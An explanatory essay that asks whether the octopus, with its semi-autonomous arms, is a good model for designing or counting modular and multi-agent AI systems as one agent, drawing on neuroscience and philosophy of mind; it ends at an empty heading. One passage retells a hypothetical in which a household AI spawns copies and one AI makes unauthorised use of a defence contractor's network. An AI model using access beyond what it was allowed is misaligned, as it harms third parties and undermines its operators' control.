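# Octopus arm autonomy as a model for coherence in modular and multi-agent AI

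## What does the octopus comparison claim about AI?

An octopus has about 500 million neurons, close to the range for dogs, and most of them lie outside its head. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* puts about 350 million in the arms, in small knots of nerve tissue (ganglia) at the base of each sucker. Other counts are a little lower. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts three-fifths of the neurons in the arms, only 45 to 50 million in the brain, and the rest in the optic lobes. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* gives about 330 million for the peripheral nervous system. On any of these figures, the neurons in the arms far outnumber those in the brain proper. Godfrey-Smith reports in *The Mind of an Octopus* that even a surgically removed arm can reach and grasp. Yet the octopus acts as one animal when it learns mazes, unscrews jars and escapes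 from its tank while nobody is watching.

Engineers who build AI systems from many components have found the octopus comparison attractive. If eight arms, each with much of its own nervous tissue, can belong to one animal, perhaps a dozen programs, each handling part of a task, can belong to one artificial agent. Some writers recommend using the octopus as a model for designing such systems. Others conclude that a system of this kind already is a single agent. These claims need different evidence, but writers often don't distinguish them.

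### The terms

A part of a system is *semi-autonomous* if it can sense and act locally without detailed instructions, but the rest of the system can still direct it. A delivery driver who chooses her own route but turns back when the depot calls is semi-autonomous. A hammer isn't, because it does nothing by itself, and neither is a competitor's driver, because the depot can't direct him.

An *agent* takes in information about its surroundings and acts on it to pursue a goal. Bringsjord, Sundar G and colleagues (2018) point out in *Tentacular Artificial Intelligence, and the Architecture Thereof, Introduced* that even a program that computes factorials meets the textbook definition. Software developers usually mean something narrower. Willison (2025), who writes a widely read weblog on AI tools, defines agents as "LLMs calling tools in a loop to achieve a goal". An LLM, or large language model,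 is a program that produces text one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time.

A system is *coherent* when the actions of its parts fit together in pursuit of one set of aims. Whether an octopus also has a single stream of experience is a separate question about the unity of consciousness.

A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that determine how it behaves, and they are identical in every copy of the model. An *instance* is one running copy with its own context, which is the text it works from. A *tool call* is a model's structured request for outside software to do something, such as run a search, and return the result.

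An *orchestrator* is a model that divides a task, gives the pieces to other model runs and combines their results. Each of those runs is called a *subagent* and works in its own context. Willison quotes an example from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, where the task was to name the board members of every information-technology company in the S&P 500. An orchestrator found the answers by splitting the job among subagents, while a single agent searching step by step failed.

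An *expert* is part of a model, whereas a subagent is a whole model at work. A mixture-of-experts model is a single neural network with many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

### Three claims

The most modest claim, the existence claim, is that semi-autonomous parts can make up one coherent agent.

1. Each arm of an octopus is semi-autonomous.
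2. The arms stay semi-autonomous in the intact animal, and not only after an experimenter has cut them off.
3. The intact animal is one coherent agent, and the arms are among its parts.
4. Therefore semi-autonomous parts can make up one coherent agent.

One real case is enough to prove that something is possible, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise. Readers tend to overlook the premise about the intact animal. A severed arm shows what an arm can do without a brain, which is different from what the brain leaves to the arm in an intact animal.

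The conclusion also does not cover what holds the parts together. The claim that AI components can make up one coherent agent needs two more premises: that the components are semi-autonomous in the same sense as the arms, and that software has a working counterpart to whatever integrates the arms. *Distributed Cognition*, an anonymous wiki page, omits these premises. It presents the octopus as "an existence proof that this architecture can scale to genuine intelligence", meaning the architecture of a loose group of specialised AI agents. But the same page lists what makes the animal cohere, including hormones that set the state of the whole body and a brain that sets the context for action, so the octopus is an existence proof only for an arrangement that includes those things.

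The design claim is that engineers should build AI this way. It depends on the existence claim and two further premises. The first is that the arrangement outperforms the alternatives at the work AI systems do. The second is that the features engineers copy are the ones responsible for the octopus's success. An octopus has to control eight soft arms that can bend almost anywhere, and heavy local control may well be an adaptation to that body. A coding assistant has no such body, so only measurements on AI systems can show whether the same division of labour suits it.

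The counting claim is that a system of many AI components should count as one agent. It still needs a rule for counting (say, that enough coherence among the parts makes them one agent) and evidence that the system in question satisfies the rule. Existing rules disagree. *Agentic AI for Scientific Discovery* (2025) defines a single agent as one that reaches its goal without help or feedback from other AI agents, which would rule out any orchestrator that depends on its subagents. The European Commission defines agentic AI as a system of several agents under coordination. *Mind The Gap* (2026) rejects that definition for confusing the number of agents with the nature of agency, which it says consists of a continuous loop of perceiving, reasoning and acting, together with access to tools.

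Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) use an invented case in *How to Count AIs* to show why the number of agents in an AI system matters outside philosophy. A household assistant starts seventeen copies of itself to improve the internet connection, consults another company's model and sends out a group of small, cheap models. Along the way, one of the AIs makes unauthorised use of a defence contractor's network. It is unclear whether the assistant and its copies are one agent or eighteen, and the small models, they suggest, may be merely "appendages" of the larger ones. For legal purposes they look for stable units with coherent goals, because penalising the wrong unit deters nobody. They don't think today's AI systems reliably sort themselves into such units, so they propose a new kind of corporation, with human owners and AI managers, to encourage them to do so.

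### Who has made which claim

Most writing that compares AI to octopuses is about design. In *The Octopus as a Model for Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Íñiguez called the animal "a superb model for efficient cognition" and drew five principles from it for groups of robots. Each member should be aware of its surroundings and abilities, act autonomously, and look for new work when it finishes a task. The group should accept new members and keep working when it loses some.

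The mechanism is a shared pool of tasks. Íñiguez argues that in an ordinary multiprocessor, the central processor wastes time handing out work, and the others sit idle until it does. In his scheme, the central processor posts tasks to the pool, and the other processors or robots send software agents to fetch tasks that match their abilities. In his prototype, a gyroscope posted "move left" and "move right" tasks, and modified toy tanks picked them up. He provides videos but no measurements, so the demonstration can't show that the pool works better than central assignment.

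The biology behind the scheme is also imprecise. One passage puts all 500 million of the octopus's neurons in its brain, and another puts two-thirds of them in the arms. Íñiguez bases the openness to new members on octopuses regrowing lost arms, but regrowth replaces an arm rather than adding one. He bases the search for new work on a finding that octopuses have no preferred arm, but that doesn't show that an arm looks for tasks. According to *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?*, the brain selects, starts and ends a behaviour, while the arm nervous system holds the details of the movement, which sounds more like the brain assigning tasks than like a pool.

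*Hierarchical control and learning of a foraging CyberOctopus* (2023) follows the animal more closely. Its controller for an artificial octopus has a central level that picks a behaviour (such as crawling or reaching for food), an arm level that generates the muscle activations, and local responses to obstacles. The design claim is better supported here than in most cases, because the machine and the animal face much the same problem of coordinating several soft arms.

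"Tentacular AI" differs from these proposals because it doesn't rely on any premise about octopuses. Bringsjord and colleagues use tentacles as a figure of speech for reach and call their conception "independent of terrestrial biology". They describe an agent that first proves it has no plan for reaching a goal alone and then recruits others over a network. In their household example, the agent has to get a cup onto a saucer after the family beagle has mangled the robot that would normally do it, so the agent asks a person at the table or sends a toy blimp. Bender and Koller's "octopus test" of 2020 is also a different argument. It concerns whether a system can learn meaning from the form of language alone, and uses the example of an octopus eavesdropping on an undersea cable.

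The people who now use the phrase "octopus architecture" are mainly developers explaining their own products. Newecki's *Stop Building Humanoid Agents* contrasts this architecture with a "humanoid" model, in which a central language model has to approve every correction, even of a missing colon. In his coding system, CORE, a "limb" writes code, tests it in a private overlay of the file system and repairs it without involving the orchestrator. A separate step checks the code against fixed rules before it is written to disk. He claims gains in speed, safety and reasoning but reports no figures. The contrast in his title is also overstated, since humans have local reflexes too.

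Goodman, in *The octopus architecture for AI agents*, describes a personal assistant, TorkBot, with a central "brain" directing "many semi-autonomous appendages". The user talks in one foreground conversation, which passes long jobs to other "lanes", each with its own context. By Goodman's account, the design came out of dead ends and gradual improvement, and its purpose is to manage context. He insists that the octopus idea "is doing actual work here", but it seems to describe the result well without giving a reason to expect that the design would work.

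His project also raises the question of how many agents there are. In *Building a continuous, durable personal agent* he complains that an earlier assistant's separate chats "were basically with different agents". To fix this, he puts every exchange with the user through a single conversation, so the unity he wants comes from continuity at the centre and depends little on the arms.

*Agents are Octopuses*, an essay by samzliu, makes the existence and counting claims most openly. It says that each arm of the octopus "seems to act independently", yet "it is clear they are as one". The product behind the essay, Stash, is a shared memory that the coding assistants of a whole engineering team can search. The essay defines an agent's identity by its weights and the management of its context. By that definition, two assistants that run on different companies' models, each with its own context, are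 still two agents when they share a memory, even if they are called arms. The only figure given, a bug fixed about 46 per cent faster when two agents worked on it through Stash, comes from a single test by the seller.

Two further texts use the word "arm" broadly. *Part III*, a chapter of an online book on building with AI, compares a command-line agent to an octopus in a box that reaches out with its tools. OctoLLM's *Core Concept* recommends "Mixture-of-Experts + Orchestrator" and gives the arms their own tools, so its comparison includes three kinds of component. A companion page, *Biological Inspiration*, compares the ring of nerves between the arms to a message bus, the software channel through which modules communicate.

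| Source | What plays the brain | What plays the arms | Main claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Íñiguez | A processor that posts tasks | Other processors, or robots | Design |
| *Hierarchical control and learning of a foraging CyberOctopus* | A central decision-maker | Controllers for soft arms | Design |
| Newecki | An orchestrator | Agents with local test-and-repair loops | Design |
| Goodman | The foreground conversation | Lanes with separate contexts | Design, with an interest in counting |
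| samzliu | A shared memory | A team's coding assistants | Existence and counting |
| OctoLLM | An orchestrator | Specialist modules with their own tools | Design |

None of these essays tests the design claim. A system that borrows only the animal's name comes closer. In *Octopus*, Sha, Li and Zhao (2026) trained a small language model to split a search task into parallel branches under a root orchestrator, a design they justify on computational grounds. On BrowseComp-Plus, a benchmark of multi-step search questions, the branching system answered 49.6 per cent correctly after reinforcement learning (training by reward), against 32.1 per cent for a single agent that also had reinforcement learning. Before that training, branching made almost no difference, with scores of 26.3 per cent with it and 26.0 per cent without. These are the builders' own figures for one kind of task, but they suggest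 that semi-autonomous branches are of little use until the system has learned to coordinate them.

### Four tests of coherence

Coherence comes in degrees, so comparing an animal with software requires more definite criteria. The four tests below are a working checklist for this comparison, not a standard from the literature. The examples come from a restaurant kitchen.

1. The system resolves conflicts between its parts. Two cooks need the only oven at different temperatures, and the head chef or a standing rule settles who goes first.
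2. Information from one part can change what others do. A waiter hears that a guest is allergic to nuts, and the pastry cook, who has never seen the guest, leaves off the praline.
3. The whole can redirect or stop a part. The guest cancels, and the chef tells a cook to abandon a half-finished dish.
4. The parts work to common ends. The cooks are all trying to get the same dinner served, as two rival caterers who had rented the room for the evening would not be.

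The developers' designs vary in how well they meet the tests on this list. In OctoLLM's plan, the orchestrator settles conflicts by explicit rules. Newecki's design can stop a limb at the last step, when it writes to disk, but Newecki describes no way to reconcile two limbs' private rewrites of the same file. Samzliu's shared memory carries information between assistants but gives the centre no way to halt them. Goodman wants the foreground conversation to observe and steer long tasks in near real time, which would meet the redirection test if it works.

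A system could pass all four tests and still leave the counting claim open. A good restaurant kitchen passes them, yet it is made up of several people, any of whom could resign. But a guest who gets food poisoning can sue the restaurant as a single party. The number of agents depends partly on the purpose of the count, and the octopus comparison can't settle how many agents there are in a cluster of AI models.

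## How do eight semi-autonomous arms act as one animal?

The existence claim holds only if the arms of a living octopus do a good deal by themselves and the animal is still one agent. Biologists have evidence for both, but much of their evidence about what the arms do comes from severed arms.

### What an arm does without the brain

A thick axial nerve cord runs down the middle of each arm. Smaller cords run through the surrounding muscle, and every sucker has its own ganglion. Together these make up the *arm nervous system*. *Motor control pathways in the nervous system of Octopus vulgaris arm* (Zullo, Eichenstein and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fibres carrying commands from the brain don't connect directly to the arm muscles. They connect to nerve cells in the cord, which drive the muscles. Even a movement that the brain starts therefore depends on the arm's own circuits.

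An octopus arm's reflex circuits keep working after the arm is severed. Rowell (1963), in *Excitatory and Inhibitory Pathways in the Arm of Octopus*, used fine electrodes and small cuts to trace reflexes in isolated arms. The circuits for a single sucker's reflex lay in the ganglia on the sucker side of the arm's nerve cord. Stimulating that side could also affect many suckers, together or in sequence, so the cord must also link suckers along the arm.

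Severed arms also withdraw from harm. Scientific American's *Even Severed Octopus Arms Have Smart Moves* describes a 2013 experiment on ten common octopuses. The researchers killed the animals and kept their severed arms in chilled seawater for up to an hour. When they pinched a hanging arm, it shortened and curled into a corkscrew within a second, then slowly relaxed. Acid and tap water had a similar effect. Arms lying flat moved away from the stimulus, many by bending at a makeshift joint.

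Humans have similar reflexes. A circuit in the spinal cord, for example, jerks a person's hand back from a hot kettle. *Lessons for Robotics From the Control Architecture of the Octopus* compares the arm's circuits to those in the vertebrate spinal cord that produce the rhythm of walking and maintain posture with little help from the brain. A severed arm can recoil from a pinch without a brain, but that doesn't show that the arm has a goal or feels the pinch.

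Reaching is more impressive because it looks purposeful. An octopus reaches by forming a bend in its arm and sending it towards the tip, so that the arm unrolls at the target. In *Control of octopus arm extension by a peripheral motor program* (2001), Sumbre, Gutfreund and colleagues cut the connection between arm and brain, then stimulated the arm electrically or by touch. The arm extended in almost the same way as in a normal reach.

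This result supports the premise that the arms are semi-autonomous in the intact animal too. If the brain normally controlled every stage of a reach, severing the arm should have disrupted or at least changed the movement. It hardly changed, so the arm probably supplies most of the movement's detail even when the brain is connected. But the severed arm extended because an experimenter stimulated it, so the experiment doesn't show what starts a reach in a living octopus or where the target comes from.

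### How much passes between brain and arms

In humans, different patches of the motor cortex control different parts of the body, so stimulating one patch can move a finger. In *Nonsomatotopic Organization of the Higher Motor Centers in Octopus*, Zullo, Sumbre and colleagues (2009) looked for a similar map in the basal lobes, the octopus's highest motor centres. They stimulated these lobes in freely moving animals, using 35 electrodes, according to MindBlog's *How would you control eight legs?* (2009). No site moved one arm alone. Stronger currents produced more complex movements, built from simpler components.

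This suggests that the basal lobes represent actions rather than body parts. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* concludes that the brain's motor commands are global and go to several or all arms. But an electrode is a crude substitute for the brain's normal activity, so failing to move a single arm with a current doesn't prove that the brain can't do it. Later maze experiments show that an octopus can direct a single arm.

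Another common argument for autonomy is that few nerve fibres connect the arms to the brain. Writers often cite a figure of about 30,000 fibres linking the brain, the optic lobes and the arms, but that is probably a count of the outgoing fibres alone. The anatomist J. Z. Young's 1971 count, which Zullo and colleagues were still using in 2019, gives about 32,000 fibres carrying commands out to the arms and about 140,000 carrying information back to the brain. The total is about 172,000, nearly six times the popular figure.

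Even so, the link between the brain and the arms is narrow for so many neurons. Each arm has more than 40 million neurons, about 380,000 of which are motor neurons, the cells that drive muscle. If the 32,000 outgoing fibres are the total for all eight arms, each arm has about 4,000 of them, or one for every 95 motor neurons. With so few fibres, the brain can't control each motor neuron separately.

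The brain has few nerve fibres running to the arms, which limits how detailed its commands can be, but a simple command can still have a large effect on what the arms do.

### The brain selects a movement and the arm fills it in

The octopus can't send detailed instructions to every muscle, so it relies on *motor programmes*, stored patterns of movement that the brain needs only to select, aim and scale. An arm could bend in a practically unlimited number of ways, but Levy and Hochner (2017), in *Embodied Organization of Octopus vulgaris Morphology, Vision, and Locomotion*, estimate that the brain has to control only three or four variables in a reach. Two set the direction of the base of the arm, a third controls the wave of stiffening that pushes a bend along the arm, and a possible fourth controls how far the arm lengthens behind the bend.

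Measurements of living animals fit this account. Gutfreund, Flash and colleagues (1996) found in *Organization of octopus arm movements* that reaches of different speeds and lengths had the same velocity profile once they corrected for those differences. When an octopus extended two arms together for the same purpose, the profiles were identical. One command from the brain, carried out by similar machinery in each arm, would produce that pattern.

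Only part of the octopus's behaviour has such a clear explanation. Kennedy, Buresch and colleagues (2020), in *Octopus arms exhibit exceptional flexibility*, noted that researchers had described just two distinct motor plans for the arms, reaching and fetching. Nobody has shown that the brain controls everything else an octopus does, such as opening a jar, in the same way.

A general command also has to take effect at the right place on the arm, since an octopus can start a movement at almost any point along it. A separate fibre could run from the brain to each stretch of arm, or each fibre could make contact with many stretches as it passed.

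Zullo and colleagues tested these possibilities on 19 pieces of arm. They dissected out the nerve cord, left a strip of muscle attached at the middle and stimulated the long fibres at various distances on either side of it. If each fibre ran outwards to a single place, only stimulation from the brain's side should make the muscle contract. Stimulation from either side did so, and the current needed was unrelated to the distance from the muscle over the 30 millimetres tested.

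The result supports the idea that the brain broadcasts a general command along the arm, although the experiment couldn't exclude a small number of dedicated fibres. It also means something other than the brain's signal must determine where the arm bends. Zullo and colleagues propose that local touch does this, and that the nerve cord combines the general command with a signal from the suckers.

Fetching food shows how that could work. The octopus briefly turns its boneless arm into something like a jointed limb with three segments. A group of suckers on the outermost segment holds the food, and the other two segments are about equal in length. Where the joints form depends on where the food touched the arm, so the same command to fetch can produce a different shape each time.

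Signal delay is another reason for the octopus to handle details locally. Zullo and colleagues measured signals travelling along the cord at 2.5 to 3 metres per second. At that speed, a signal takes roughly a tenth of a second to travel the length of a 25-centimetre arm, and a round trip to the brain takes twice as long, not counting the brain's processing time.

### The brain can direct a single arm

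Besides responding to the global commands seen in the stimulation experiments, an octopus can use vision to direct a single arm. Gutnick and colleagues (2011) built a clear maze with three compartments and marked the one with food using a visual cue. Octopuses learned to get the food by guiding one arm through the maze to the marked compartment. Because they saw the cue with their eyes, information from the head must have affected where the arm went.

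A 2020 follow-up tested the opposite direction, from arm to brain. *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an article from the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology, describes the two experiments. Both used an opaque Y-shaped maze in which the octopus could see neither the food nor its own arm.

In the first experiment, six octopuses had to learn whether food lay to the left or the right. They pushed or unrolled an arm quickly through the tube, and a net blocked the food if they chose the wrong side. Five of the six succeeded. To repeat the successful movement without seeing it, the animal must have had some sense of what its arm was doing.

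In the second maze, another six octopuses had to learn whether the rough or the smooth tube led to food, and the researchers varied which side each texture was on. Five of the six also learned. Their arms moved more slowly than in the first maze, felt the texture of a tube, and then either continued or switched to the other side.

In both experiments, octopuses that had learned the task could do it with arms they hadn't used before. If each arm had learned separately, a new arm would have had to start from scratch. The brain is more likely to have shared the lesson than the direct nerve connections between the arms, because in older experiments on learning by touch, which Wells reviewed in 1978, octopuses lost this kind of learning after particular brain lobes were removed.

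The experiments show that what an arm learns isn't confined to that arm. But twelve animals is a small sample, and the experiments don't show how much information the brain has about an arm's position at any moment.

### A chemical keeps the arms from grabbing each other

Each octopus arm has hundreds of suckers that tend to stick to whatever they touch, so we would expect the arms to grab one another constantly. With so few nerve fibres running from the brain to the arms, the brain would find it very difficult to keep track of every sucker.

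Nesher and colleagues (2014) offered freshly amputated octopus arms various things to grasp, and the suckers never attached to octopus skin. The arms did grab skinned arms, and extracts of the skin weakened the suckers' grip on other surfaces. Nesher and colleagues concluded that a chemical in the skin keeps the arms from grabbing each other by blocking the reflex that makes a sucker attach.

Octopus skin carries a signal that makes a sucker let go. This prevents one kind of conflict between arms without a message to the brain, and without any need to identify or locate the arm that the sucker has touched.

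The brain seems able to override the rule, however. Living octopuses sometimes seized an amputated arm, which other amputated arms did not do. They were also more likely to treat an amputated arm as food if it came from another octopus, which suggests that they can tell their own arms from others'. Amputated arms therefore show only the suckers' default behaviour, which the whole animal does not always follow.

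### Nerves link the arms and the parts of each arm

The arms are connected to one another by nerves that bypass the brain. A ring of nerve tissue links their bases, and Chang and Hale (2023) recorded signals passing through it. A signal took about 24 milliseconds to cross between neighbouring arms and weakened as it travelled to more distant ones. Neuroscience News' *Unique Features of Octopus Create an Entirely New Way of Designing a Nervous System* reports that Hale and her colleagues also found that some of the smaller nerve cords, which help the animal sense its arms' movements, connect arms on opposite sides of the body.

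These connections could let one arm adjust quickly to another. *Multiple Longitudinal Tracts in the Cephalopod Arm Sensorimotor System* (Olson and Ragsdale, 2026) suggests that they probably carry some of the coordination needed for walking on the seafloor or turning a ball. But a signal passing between arms doesn't prove that it coordinates them, and it is still uncertain how far crawling depends on the brain. *Octopuses Propelled by Wormlike Movement* (Shen, 2013) reports that several scientists warned it was premature to conclude that octopus limbs lack central coordination. One of them, Dyhr, suggested that a weak central template for crawling might be hard to see because the animal keeps adjusting its movements to what it senses.

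An arm must also coordinate its own parts. For *Neuronal segmentation in cephalopod arms*, Olson, Schulz and Ragsdale (2025) studied tissue from 17 California two-spot octopuses and three squid. In the octopus arms, the nerve cells of the axial cord form a series of segments, about seven or eight for each sucker. The squid had clear segments in their arms and in the sucker-covered ends of their tentacles, but not in the tentacle stalks, which have no suckers. The segments therefore seem to be related to controlling flexible limbs that have suckers.

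The anatomy suggests that each arm's thousand-plus segments work together rather than as separate little brains. Nerves from neighbouring segments go to different parts of the muscle, and only several segments together cover all of it. A single segment therefore couldn't control its own slice of arm even if it had the circuits to do so. As the news site Infobae pointed out in October 2026, the finding describes a structure and doesn't show that segments make decisions of their own.

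In their later study, also of 17 octopuses, Olson and Ragsdale traced long bundles of fibres running between the segments. They describe a hierarchy in which each sucker's ganglion handles local sensing and movement, the cord connects the suckers, and the long bundles connect distant parts of the arm. They add that the bundles may coordinate movement, but that confirming this would require recording the signals the fibres carry.

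### One reach for food

The experiments used different animals and methods, but together they give a plausible account of what happens when an octopus sees a crab and reaches for it.

1. The eyes and optic lobes detect the crab, and the brain selects a reach.
2. The brain aims the base of the arm and triggers the movement. How it confines the command to one arm is unclear, since stimulating the basal lobes never moved an arm alone.
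3. The arm's nerve cord activates the muscles in sequence. A wave of stiffening travels outwards and drives the bend towards the tip. The brain may adjust the arm's length, but it doesn't need to specify each contraction.
4. Suckers touch the crab, and circuits in the arm make them grip and bring in their neighbours. If they touch another of the octopus's arms on the way, the chemical in its skin keeps them from attaching.

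The division of labour is less certain when the octopus can't see its prey. *How octopuses use and recruit additional arms* describes an experiment in which octopuses put an arm through an opening in a dome and swept it around inside to find a hidden item. The arm nervous system may control these sweeps with little help from the brain, though the experiment didn't test that directly. The sweeps were only moderately good at finding the item. The octopuses often used three, four or five arms at once to explore the dome and handle the item, while their other arms held on to the outside.

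One case suggests that this arrangement can cope with a change in the number of limbs. A wild octopus's injured arm regrew with a fork in it, and the animal used both branches. This is easier to explain if the brain sends general commands and the arm fills in the details than if the brain needs a separate connection to every stretch of arm. But this is a single animal, and we can't tell from its behaviour whether the brain, the arm or both adapted to the extra branch.

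### The octopus on the four tests

A chemical in the octopus's skin reliably stops its arms from seizing each other, though the brain can apparently override this effect. It is less clear from these experiments how the animal settles other conflicts, such as two arms pulling the same object in different directions.

The evidence is strongest for information sharing. An octopus can use what one arm has felt in a maze to guide another arm that has never been inside it. Vision can also change where an arm goes.

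The mazes also provide good evidence of redirection. Octopuses steered an arm towards a visual mark, and in the texture task the arm changed course after touching the wrong surface. The change followed a rule the animal had learned, so it was more than a fixed reflex in the arm. There is less direct evidence that the brain can stop any movement at any point, and a fast reach may be harder to interrupt than a slow search.

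The arms also work toward common ends. Some hold the animal steady while others search. They bring food to one mouth, so an arm can't get food for itself by working against the others.

The octopus therefore supports the existence claim, but as an example that includes a brain. Its arms are autonomous in that they work out much of the detail of their movements locally, but calling them independent of a central brain would overstate the evidence. In the mazes, the octopus learned where the food was and sent whichever arm it was using to get it. The severed arms in Sumbre's experiments could perform the same kind of reach, but they had no food to reach for and extended only when an experimenter triggered the movement.

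## Is an octopus one mind or several?

An octopus that steers an arm through a maze by sight is acting as one animal, but its behavior could still involve several minds. Philosophers usually ask how many *subjects* there are, where a subject is whatever has the experiences. Most people assume that each animal contains exactly one. *Counting subjects* (Gottlieb and Fischer, 2024) uses the name "multitudes view" for the idea that normal adults of some species contain more than one conscious subject at a time. For the octopus, the main candidates are two subjects (the brain, and the arms as a group) and nine (the brain and each arm separately).

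An octopus cannot tell us what its experience is like, so much of the argument begins with people who have had surgery to divide their brains and can describe their experience.

### Split-brain patients and two kinds of unity

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum, the thick band of nerve fibres that joins the two halves of the human brain, to stop epileptic seizures from spreading. Birch, Schnell and Clayton (2020) describe the best-known result in *Dimensions of Animal Consciousness*. When an experimenter shows such a patient different things on the left and the right, the patient can name only what was on the right, but draws what was on the left when asked to use the left hand. This happens because the left half of the brain handles most language but receives only what lies to the right, while the right half guides the left hand.

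Philosophers describe the division in these patients by distinguishing two kinds of unity. Two experiences have *access unity* if the person can report them together and use them together in reasoning and in deciding what to do. They have *phenomenal unity* if there is something it is like to have both at once, beyond what each is like alone. For example, someone who smells coffee while listening to rain normally has a single experience that includes both.

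In the laboratory, split-brain patients lack access unity between what they see on the left and on the right. Philosophers disagree about whether they also lack phenomenal unity. In a 2018 book, Schechter made the fullest case that they do, concluding that each patient contains two subjects. Gottlieb and Fischer reconstruct her argument roughly as follows.

1. People who have lost one half of the brain are still conscious.
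2. Each half of a split brain, taken together with the rest of the body, is an internal duplicate of such a person. A duplicate of something that can support consciousness can support it too, so both halves can produce experiences.
3. Experiences have phenomenal unity only if they have access unity. The experiences of the two halves lack access unity, so they lack phenomenal unity as well.
4. All the experiences that one subject has at a given moment are phenomenally unified. The two sets of experiences therefore belong to two subjects.

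The third step is the most controversial. Bayne and Chalmers hold that a patient's experience may be unified even though the patient can't report or use all of it together. People may experience more than they can report, in which case a failure to report two things together doesn't prove that they experience them separately.

Decades of tests haven't settled whether split-brain surgery divides consciousness. In *Split-Brain*, de Haan, Corballis, Hillyard and colleagues (2020) found that the surgery disrupts integration in everything from perception to attention, while the control of action seems to stay unified. They judged the evidence too thin to decide the question, and suggested that the answer may lie somewhere between yes and no. Schechter and Bayne, who disagree about these patients, both co-wrote the review.

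One later study, *Visual integration across fixation*, favours unity. In its two experiments, a split-brain patient no longer combined visual information from the two sides automatically but could still do so deliberately. The researchers concluded that the conscious mind remains whole and only unconscious processing divides. But their conclusion rests on a single patient, and it depends on the disputed link between access and experience, because combining information deliberately is a form of access.

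Schechter's argument doesn't work for an octopus, even if every step is right for humans. It relies on people who live with half a brain and are plainly conscious, but an octopus arm isn't a duplicate of anything we already know to be conscious. So anyone who thinks the arms have experiences needs a different argument.

### Carls-Diamante's case for divided experience

The philosopher Sidney Carls-Diamante has offered several arguments on this question. The earliest, in *The octopus and the unity of consciousness* (2017), is based on the layout of the nervous system. The brain, the optic lobes and the arms each do a great deal by themselves and communicate little. If octopuses are conscious, and the structure of an animal's consciousness matches that of its nervous system, an octopus may well lack unified consciousness.

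It also depends on how sparse the connections between the brain and the arms are. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* (2022) uses the popular figure of about 30,000 fibres, which is probably much too low. No one knows how thin a connection has to be before experience divides. *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy* describes a patient, BT, whose surgeons left only a small part of the corpus callosum intact. On tasks that normally reveal a split brain, he did about as well as people who had never had the operation. A narrow link can evidently support a lot of integration, although even a remnant of the human corpus callosum probably contains far more fibres than connect an octopus's brain to its arms.

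In a 2019 paper that Gottlieb and Fischer discuss at length, Carls-Diamante argues that each arm is a cognitive system in its own right. To qualify, a part must have a clear anatomical boundary and be able to do its job alone. An octopus arm qualifies because it can still grasp and reach when severed, whereas the human visual cortex would process nothing if removed. On her account, cognition requires little more than coordinating sensation with movement.

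Gottlieb and Fischer object that this draws a conclusion about intact octopuses from what happens to mutilated ones. By the same reasoning, every ordinary person would contain two minds, because cutting the corpus callosum might produce two. Severing an arm might instead create a new mind, just as an amoeba becomes two by dividing, in which case the arm had no separate mind beforehand. Carls-Diamante partly concedes the point, allowing that the arms' systems may be "subsumed under the central, brain-based system when the animal is intact".

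Another way to count minds, which Gottlieb and Fischer take from Schechter, is to look at how mental states affect one another. They can do so directly only within a single mind, and otherwise always need an intermediary, such as speech or a gesture. What an octopus sees can guide its arm through a maze without any such intermediary, so by this test the brain and the arm look like parts of one mind.

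The 2022 article goes furthest, suggesting that an arm may have its own field of experience. This would be a very simple consciousness, an awareness of the surroundings without reflection on that awareness. Carls-Diamante points out that an arm both senses and acts. Its orderly rows of suckers may also let it map its own position, which the brain seems unable to do. The arm's nerves may store a record of recent activity for minutes or up to an hour.

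Carls-Diamante also argues from the function of consciousness. The psychologist Ezequiel Morsella has proposed that conscious states help settle conflicts between parts of the brain that would otherwise drive the muscles in different directions. Carls-Diamante thinks octopus arms, which can move in almost unlimited ways, might need the same help. But the conflicts are mostly between arms, and settling them takes something beyond a single arm. Morsella's proposal therefore fits one field of experience for the whole animal at least as well as it fits a separate field for each arm.

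Carls-Diamante describes the article as "largely (and admittedly) speculative". She accepts that there is reason to think an intact octopus has a single conscious field, and suggests that the arms' fields could merge with one another and then with the brain's. An arm would then have separate experience only after it was detached. So her boldest claim, that there may be something it is like to be an arm, is compatible with an intact octopus having one mind.

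The main gap in all of this is that an arm may act independently, and even have a mind of some kind, without any conscious experience. Gottlieb and Fischer describe a patient known as P.S., whose brain damage stopped her noticing one side of what she saw. When she was shown two drawings of a house, one with flames on that side, she consistently preferred to live in the house that wasn't burning, although she had no conscious experience of the fire. If unconscious perception can guide such a choice, then an arm's grasping and reaching are weak evidence of experience.

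### Godfrey-Smith's changing number of selves

Godfrey-Smith has long taken seriously the possibility that an octopus has multiple selves. The Harvard Gazette's *Thinking like an octopus* (2010) reports an observation that he thought might support this. When an octopus is in an unfamiliar tank with food in the middle, some of its arms seem to crowd into a corner for safety while others seem to pull it towards the food. The article allows for other explanations, and a single mind could produce the same behaviour by using different arms for different goals, as a person on a ladder does when reaching for a paintbrush with one hand and holding on with the other.

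In a 2020 book, Godfrey-Smith urged readers to "at least consider the possibility that an octopus is a being with multiple selves". In the version he develops there, the number of subjects changes from moment to moment. As Gottlieb and Fischer describe it, there is one subject while the brain is directing the arms, and when the brain leaves them to themselves, the arms together form a second. This fits the mixture of control that Godfrey-Smith sees in the maze experiment, where the eyes set the arm's overall path while the arm seems to feel its way locally. In 2019, however, he had written that an octopus probably doesn't contain two subjects or nine.

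He also thinks that the two subjects may share some feelings while they are apart, according to Gottlieb's *Octopuses (Probably) Don't Have Nine Minds*. If the animal were in pain while its arms explored by themselves, the pain would be part of one experience with what the eyes see and part of another with what the arms touch, but nothing would experience the sight and the touch together. Philosophers call this *partial unity*.

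The blog post *Cephalopods, Split-Brains and Siamese Twins* (2020) gives an intuitive objection to partial unity, that "a feeler cannot feel another feeler's feeling". Two subjects might have similar pains at the same moment, but there would be two pains. This objection assumes that every feeling belongs to exactly one subject, which believers in partial unity deny. It shows that partial unity is hard to imagine but doesn't settle whether it could happen.

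### The case for one mind

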